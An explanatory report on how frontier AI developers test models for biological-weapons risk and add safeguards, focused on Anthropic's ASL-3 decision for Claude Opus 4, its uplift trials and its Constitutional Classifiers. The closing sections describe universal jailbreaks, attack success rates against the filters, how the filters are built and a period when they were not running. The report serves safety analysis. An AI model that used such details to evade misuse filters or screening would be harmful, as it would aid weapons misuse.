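# Frontier AI test results that led developers to add safeguards

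## How does a test result oblige a developer to add safeguards?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, test each new model before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. Much of this testing covers biological and chemical weapons and hacking. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules under which they promise to release a model only with stronger protections if tests show it is capable enough in one of these fields. At first the rules required little, because the models were too weak to trigger them. Since May 2025, developers have repeatedly found a dangerous ability in a new model, or failed to rule one out, and released the model with protections that its predecessors lacked.

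In mid-2025 the obligation was largely self-imposed. It rested on a public promise, and the company that made the promise also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Law has since begun to play a role. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, the company kept a separate compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

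In all of these rules, a capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which the developer thinks stronger protections are necessary. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse or steal.

### The tests

Developers use indirect tests to learn whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, rather than letting a novice try to make one. These tests vary widely in cost and in how closely they resemble the real task.

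Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic counts a model's score as notable once it matches the human expert average of about 22 per cent.

Agent tasks give the model a long job instead of a question. Anthropic built two of its tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. In these, the model must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and an end-to-end score above 0.80 counts as notable. In another Anthropic task, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders.

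The remaining two kinds of test need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. In a human uplift trial, some participants work on a task with the model and others work without it. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers all four kinds.

Developers can't run every test on every release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates automated "scalable evaluations", which every covered model undergoes, from "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, which the company uses when it wants more evidence. Anthropic skipped red-teaming and uplift trials for Opus 4.8 because it had already assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. That is reasonable up to a point, but it means relying heavily on the few models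 that are fully tested. Tests involving people also seem to matter most for the hardest judgements. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, concluded that Anthropic's finding on that model depended mostly on weaknesses found in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement.

In any kind of test, a refusal can hide an ability, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to testing without safety training because attackers may get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's protections) or steal the model. It also commits Anthropic to allowing for the tools, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could bring.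 OpenAI likewise tests with a version that almost never refuses, and treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

### From threat model to release

Anthropic's policy, as it stood when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, shows the chain in most detail.

1. Staff draw up a threat model: who might do harm, by what route, and at which points they would get stuck without AI. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that the danger lay mostly in long, repeated assistance with processes that often fail, and much less in single facts, as the company reports in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). This shaped the safeguards as well as the tests.
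2. The company writes down a threshold and the protections that go with it.
3. Staff check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. The trigger is a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning. A model that trips it gets the full round of tests, along with an informal forecast of how much further tuning might raise the results.
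4. A Capability Report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the evidence places the model far enough below the threshold.
5. If it doesn't, the company must put the required safeguards in place and describe them in a Safeguards Report, which the same two people approve or reject. Staff must also check that the model isn't near the next threshold up.
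6. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, receive the decision before release.

The policy also covers a model that needs safeguards before they are ready. Anthropic may use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers or sending questions in one field to a weaker model. If no stopgap is good enough, Anthropic commits to withdrawing the model or, if the missing safeguards are those against theft, to deleting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company expected this to be rare.

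OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same order, with different people in charge. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and then the safeguards. It makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. At Google, corporate councils review the response to a warning. Before general release, the responsible body must also accept the safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

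### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies set roughly the same threshold, which a model reaches when it lets people without deep expertise do what previously required experts.

Anthropic's threshold was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Crossing it triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than the ASL-2 baseline used for every earlier Anthropic model. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

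OpenAI has two levels in each field, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could fully engineer a biological threat with no human involved. A High model needs safeguards before release. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI committed to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

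Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, "CBRN uplift 1", covers a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind pairs each level with an alert threshold, a test result meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next round of testing.

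Anthropic compares the help a model gives an attacker with what the attacker could do using the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. If developers instead compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never count as significant. But a fixed baseline grows more dated over time, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. All three companies also allowed exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI could lower their requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer reached the same level of ability without comparable protections. Google could adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

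The companies differed more on hacking. OpenAI had High and Critical levels for it, and Google had two Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic had no threshold and committed only to keep assessing the risk, because it considered the right threshold and safeguards unclear.

### The names in 2026

OpenAI still uses its High and Critical capability levels, and Google still uses its Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version of Google's framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks.

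Anthropic's names changed more. The company's version history, Anthropic (2026), dates a complete rewrite of the policy to 24 February 2026, and its documents from that year refer to CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is nearly the same as the old CBRN-3. It keeps the phrase about people with basic technical backgrounds but omits radiological and nuclear weapons, and it now requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

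CB-2 is the closest equivalent to the old CBRN-4, but its scope looks different. A model could have met the CBRN-4 definition by substantially speeding up a state's existing weapons processes, even if nothing novel was involved. Since May 2026, CB-2 has applied to a model that can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Before that, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the level concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. It still uses "ASL-3" as the name of a package of protections, which it applied to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

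### When the tests can't settle it

In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic explains that a model needs them if it has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Whoever wants to release the model under the lower standard must therefore show that it is safely below the threshold, which is called a rule-out. Failure to achieve a rule-out does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

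This asymmetry decides most cases because many tests measure something an attacker would need but that would not be enough alone, such as the ability to design a working sequence or fix a failed protocol. If a model does badly at a necessary step, even with refusals removed and good tools supplied, that is decent evidence that it can't help much with the whole attack. If it does well, the developer loses a reason for confidence but learns fairly little about whether a real novice would succeed. So as models improve, developers can lose the easy ways to rule out the danger well before anyone can demonstrate it. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to its policy, which said there might be "a substantial period" when the company couldn't rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

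Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's protections before anyone knows whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and reserved the right to return to the lower standard if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. It is not entirely clear whether the policy required Anthropic to apply the protections. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which under the policy is enough to require it. But the company also wrote that it had decided to apply these protections to its next most advanced model before it knew whether the model would need them.

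The policy's weak point is that no number defines "sufficiently". An earlier version relied on prespecified tests and a sixfold safety buffer, but Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, arguing that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The decision now rests on the judgement of two executives, which is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed score. A fixed score would not obviously have been better, though, because tests go out of date quickly.

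OpenAI and Google handle the same uncertainty differently. OpenAI has no explicit rule that a model counts as crossing a threshold when tests can't rule it out. Its advisory group weighs all the evidence, may ask for a deep dive, and then decides. The company does promise to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross. Google builds its caution into the alert threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses it and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards and may put the release on hold, but the alert doesn't by itself commit Google to any particular measure.

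Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and it treats Claude Opus 5 as if it did. The company also notes that a model's exact standing matters less when the relevant protections are already in place.

### Two kinds of safeguard

Deployment safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, counter misuse of a released model. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic must show that its measures withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It needs several layers of defence, testers who try to break them, and quick repairs when anyone succeeds. The company must also set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer restrictions.

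Security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights. A thief could run the model on other machines, without filters or monitoring, and get the long, repeated assistance that the threat model describes. The ASL-3 security standard covers theft attempts by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most insiders.

 It leaves out employees who already have access to the systems that handle the weights, and state programmes that single Anthropic out.

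The companies differ on how to protect models from theft. For "CBRN uplift 1", Google DeepMind recommends only the second level of a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, because it considers the low-resourced actors it is concerned about unlikely to be able to steal a model. Anthropic's standard covers a wider range of thieves. That seems safer, since the person who steals a model may not be the one who uses it, and Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

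Developers don't always require security controls and protections against misuse at the same time. For a model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment measures. At OpenAI, security controls for a High-capability model apply during development, while protections against misuse only have to be ready before outside release.

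The main cases in which developers had to apply these rules are the following.

| Date | Developer | Model | Ability in question | Level at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | CBRN-3 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | High |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | Alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1 |
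| 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos models | Hacking | No threshold in the mid-2025 policy |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier models of that year | Hacking | High and Critical |

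## What did the tests of Claude Opus 4 show?

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessors at helping people plan a biological attack, but every plan made with its help still contained a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail. Most scores did not reach the levels that Anthropic had set to mark danger. However, the company could no longer say that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, and it had half expected this.

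### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under its ordinary ASL-2 protections, but only after a long internal review. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports two uplift trials in which participants had 12 hours, spread over two days, to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants from the contractor Sepal averaged 24% on the grading rubric with the internet alone and 50% with Claude. Anthropic staff averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic calculated that scores were 2.1 times as high with Claude. One staff member scored 91%, but nobody in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

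The other results for that model were just as hard to interpret. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task with 13 parts. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in, so this result was inconclusive. Specialists from Deloitte found that the model was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made errors that would have prevented real success. After several extra rounds of argument, the team that ran the tests and a second team assigned to challenge its conclusions judged the model far enough below the threshold. But Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

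After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the ASL-3 protections on its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic says it wanted to be ready before the protections were required, and to start early because it expected the first version to need a good deal of fixing. Some of the work was already under way when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

So by the time the results for Opus 4 came in, the stronger protections did not depend on them. A very bad result could still have changed the outcome, because the company could not have used ASL-3 protections to release a model that needed ASL-4. A reassuring result would probably not have changed much at launch, though it might have let the company drop the protections later.

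Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, while it was still working out whether the model needed that standard. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it at ASL-2. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists make biological weapons. That is a fair summary of what the tests could support, and it is much more tentative than the article's headline.

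### Which results reached the decision-makers

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some with safety training and some that were helpful-only. Different snapshots were strong in different fields, so the testers gave the company's leaders the highest score from any snapshot. The published system card mostly gives the final model's scores, and Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results it considers too sensitive to publish. The leaders who made the decision therefore saw more, and possibly higher, numbers than the public has.

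The "CBRN" label is also broader than the published evidence for ASL-3, which is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For radiological and nuclear risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results Anthropic doesn't publish.

### The uplift trial

The test closest to the actual worry was another uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its extended thinking mode and research tools but without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

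Such trials are expensive and rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with running one.

The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant had at least one critical failure, though Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the groups with Claude had substantially fewer. The gap between the two models may be a little exaggerated, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model.

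Anthropic turned these averages into a ratio:

total uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

This gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. (The rounded averages give 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones.) Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

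### Working through the ratio

The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 would require the group with the model to average 70%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. An uplift of 5, the danger line, would require an average of 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, as the percentages suggest, the uplift can't exceed 4 with this control score, and even a model that gave every participant a perfect plan would have stayed under the danger line. A model could reach an uplift of 5 only if the control group averaged 20% or less.

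The likely reason is that Anthropic borrowed the lines from a different kind of measurement. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company explains that its threat analysis concerned uplift in a "real-world" trial. A fivefold rise is easy to imagine if the chance of success starts out small, say one in a hundred. But a rubric gives partial credit, so the control group's score starts well above zero and has much less room to multiply. A plan can also score 63% and have no chance of working if it lacks an essential part.

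Anthropic argues that using similar thresholds for a written exercise is conservative, since writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out. That is reasonable for the threshold of 2.8, because a model that gives little help even on paper probably gives little in a laboratory. The argument doesn't justify the threshold of 5, which no model could have crossed.

An alternative danger line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, but Anthropic doesn't define the term. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) guess that it is the difference between the two scores divided by the score with the model, though they mention the plain difference as a more natural definition. The earlier system card, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggests a third reading. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80%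 in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 abilities, and "0.8" may be the same threshold. The three readings give very different results.

| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | Opus 4 | Highest possible value with a 25% control score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference divided by the score with the model | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Plain difference between the scores | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Average score with the model | 0.63 | 1.00 |

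On the first reading, the alternative line is the same as the original one. If the difference is 0.8 of the assisted score, the control score is the other 0.2, so the assisted score is exactly five times the control score. On the second reading, the plain difference between the scores would have to reach 0.8, which it can't. Only the third reading gives a line that a model could cross, and Opus 4 was 17 points short of it.

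The error margins are a bigger problem than the definitions. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13% but doesn't say what the margins represent. If they are standard deviations, which measure how much individual participants differed, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation puts the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio at about 1.8 to 3.6 and for Sonnet 4's at about 1.2 to 2.5. The company's two judgements would then make good sense, because the data would be compatible with Opus 4 being over the 2.8 line and much less so with Sonnet 4 being over it. But if the margins are already 95% intervals for the averages, Opus 4's range runs from about 1.4 to past the ceiling of 4, Sonnet 4's reaches about 3, and the trial ruled out very little for either model.

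Deloitte had also updated its grading rubric since the previous round. Under the new version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53 instead of about 2.1, a drop of more than a quarter for an unchanged model. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was only about 10% below the 2.8 threshold. The test wasn't precise enough to apply that threshold strictly, so I think "too close to rule out" was the right reading, even though it doesn't follow from the published rule.

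### The other biological tests

The remaining tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
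| DNA design that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not met | Not met |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Not met | Met on three |

The long virology tasks, which require the model to design a workflow and write the laboratory procedures for it, raised the most concern. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one task and scored in the inconclusive range on the other. Both scores allow five attempts, which inflates them somewhat. On a different test, Anthropic argued that the average is a fairer measure when an attacker couldn't tell which of several answers was right, and the same objection seems to apply here. Counting the best attempts is still defensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger.

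Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on these tasks. Anthropic notes that the model stayed below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, but both scores are too high to rule it out, which the company has to do to keep a model at ASL-2. Its judgement on Sonnet 4 must have rested on the other evidence: the lower uplift, and Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared.

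The knowledge questions, by contrast, gave less cause for concern. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts marked the model's answers against those of people with doctorates in the field. Opus 4 did better than the doctorate holders on 17 questions, well below the threshold of 27 and no better than older models. Anthropic considers the marking unreliable, with some reason, since one of its system cards gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 and the next gave it as 18.

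Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the human experts, so the test could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg think this is probably a mistake, since the best score they knew of was 43.8%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Both views can be right, because a test can still measure improvement after models score too high for it to rule out those capabilities.

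In the DNA task, some of the models' designs assembled properly and others evaded screening, but none did both. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory biology, Opus 4 reached human level in three of the four parts and did much worse in the fourth, which tested interpreting figures.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with and without refusal training. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. Their impression is hard to check from outside, but it probably deserves more weight than the quiz scores, because a specialist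 who spends days with a model can notice whether it recovers from a mistake or keeps track of a long problem. Those abilities matter a lot if the danger lies in long, repeated assistance.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next threshold, ASL-4. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference within the error margins. In four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling out ASL-4. An expert who spent two days on weapon design with helpful-only versions found Opus 4 about as capable as its predecessor. So the model had improved much more at guiding people through known work than at helping experts invent something.

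### Does a better plan mean a real danger?

All of this evidence comes from written answers, designs and plans. Ho and Berg looked at how eight developers tested their models for biological risks and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

Ho and Berg also object that Anthropic doesn't publish the rubric for its uplift trial, so outsiders can't tell what a score of 63% represents. Some details would be dangerous to release, but the range of possible scores surely isn't one of them. Developers also have a commercial reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay, so Ho and Berg would trust third parties more. They still credit Anthropic with the fullest reporting of the group. It described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI had described four for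 its o3 and o4-mini models.

Their more basic objection is that written tests leave out practical requirements of laboratory work. The work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. It also needs equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. An excellent plan from a model may be of little use to someone who can't keep a culture free of contamination.

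Ho and Berg don't find this objection decisive. They point out that virologists don't rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a suitable laboratory. The tests cover a decent part of the path to a weapon, and the models do well on that part. They concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The objection conflicts with this conclusion less than it may seem to, because Anthropic's policy required ruling out the risk.

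In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic reports no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people believe. The evidence for this is weak, because the trial had only eight participants and the tasks were easy. Anthropic said it was helping to fund a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

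### The laboratory trial

The same two funders supported *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February 2026. The study tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Those models included Opus 4 from the first day.

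The participants worked on five harmless tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no procedures and no teacher. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the group with models succeeding, compared with 55.3% of the group without.

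Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the fact. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit fits the data, and a modest benefit fits best. Participants with the AI models also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

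The logs give some idea of why the models didn't help more. The models explained step-by-step procedures well enough. But in the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with the models put in their first requests sooner, they were no more likely to request the right things. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without the models came to think they would have helped more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

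Anthropic's 2.8 line was for the whole path to a weapon, while the 1.42 is for one task, so the fact that the upper end of that interval, 2.62, is below 2.8 isn't enough to show that Opus 4 was safe. Small advantages could in principle multiply, and three independent tasks at 1.42 each would give about 2.9. But the pooled model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On the face of it, this is the best evidence available that novices got limited help from models of Opus 4's generation.

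The trial's result supports only limited conclusions. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the core tasks. The actual completion rates were so low that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an important effect. The participants had four hours of training in the use of language models, could not study at home, and had no motive beyond their pay. A determined attacker might learn to get more out of a model, or have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models were also those of mid-2025, apart from two that became available during the final weeks, and the result can't be applied to their successors.

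The trial also seems easier than a real attack in other ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the steps into a single project or hide what they were doing. An attacker would face all of these obstacles, and the trial did not measure how much a model would help with them.

### The case for acting early

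If the laboratory result is roughly right and Opus 4 gave novices only a modest advantage, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model that may not have needed it. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the company could have known at the time. The trial began five weeks after the launch, and its results came out nine months after the launch. To wait for them, Anthropic would have had to hold back the model for most of a year or release it under the lower standard without knowing whether that was enough.

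The two possible errors also differ greatly in the harm they could do. Unneeded protections cost money and annoy some legitimate users, but the company can remove them later. A biological attack can't be undone, and a virus may spread far beyond its first target. Anthropic describes the risk as low-probability and high-impact, and says its own staff disagree about how large it is. If the chance of a serious attack is small but real, a cheap and reversible precaution can be worth taking on evidence too weak to justify, say, banning the model.

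A company that always treats uncertainty as a reason for more protection may end up with a threshold that no strong model can be shown to fall below, especially if its trials are small and have wide margins of error. The test results would then no longer affect the decision, and the company might as well protect every strong model from the start. The contrast with Sonnet 4 suggests that Anthropic hadn't reached that point in May 2025, although the virology scores show that it was already using a fair amount of discretion.

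Better trials would help more than better thresholds. A larger group, a published scoring range and an explanation of what the margins meant would have made the 2.53 figure far more informative, with little risk of revealing dangerous information. Laboratory trials are slower, but a developer could run them on a regular schedule, which Ho and Berg suggest might be every six months, instead of before each release. In September 2025, after the laboratory work had finished but before the results were published, Anthropic still described the protections on the Opus 4 family as a precaution.

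## What did Anthropic build for ASL-3, and did it hold?

Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 to block a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and it tightened security around the model's weights. The filters made jailbreaks much harder to find, though skilled people still found some. In the worst known lapse, the filters weren't running for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used.

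### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic designed its safeguards around a threat model in which a novice needs extended help, which its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes as dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get that much help, an attacker would need a method that defeats the model's protections on most questions in the field and still leaves the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and its main aim was to make such jailbreaks rare. When the company wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use one.

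*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the filters, uses a simple model to show why universality matters. In the model, a project has N steps in sequence, and an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6 and only partial information otherwise. The 0.6 figure comes from the paper's most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Assuming independence overstates the filters' protection, because a jailbreak that works on one question will probably work on similar ones, and an attacker can try again. The paper presents the model only as an illustration.

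Anthropic provisionally left out attacks that need only a short exchange with the model, such as getting a full plan from it and then carrying the plan out alone. It considers these attacks less likely, but says it isn't confident about this and that its protection against them is weaker. However, the uplift trial that raised concern about Opus 4 gave people at most two days to write a plan, so it measured something closer to this kind of attack than to one that requires prolonged help from the model.

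The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. It acknowledged that someone could read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection on every path or filters that never fail, but rejected those readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit.

### How the filters are made

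The filters are Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained only to recognise a defined kind of harmful content. Anthropic makes them in four steps.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not do with the model. The ASL-3 version has three categories: prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. In the research version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
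2. A helpful-only model writes questions across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks. Contractors supply harmless questions, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.
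4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result. The input guard reads the user's message, and the output guard reads the answer while the model is still writing it.

The output guard has the harder job, since it must decide whether an answer is harmful before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. One high estimate is enough to end the conversation, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. Training the guard on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then produces any correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore phase it in:

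training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Most of the practical difficulty lies in setting the threshold. An early prototype was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for use in a product. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. In a test set of jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

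The classifiers also stopped far more deliberate attacks than refusal training did. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. An input guard reduced this to 2%, and the two guards together reduced it to 0.5%.

A written list is easy to change, so Anthropic can aim the filters at a new danger without inventing a new method. In May 2025, the filters used with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

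### The layers behind the filters

Anthropic expected some attacks to get through, and most of its other deployment measures are ways of finding out when that happens.

Offline monitoring reviews conversations after they take place. The monitors can be larger and slower than the live filters because no user is waiting. They therefore catch more, but they can't stop an answer the user has already read. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to the model.

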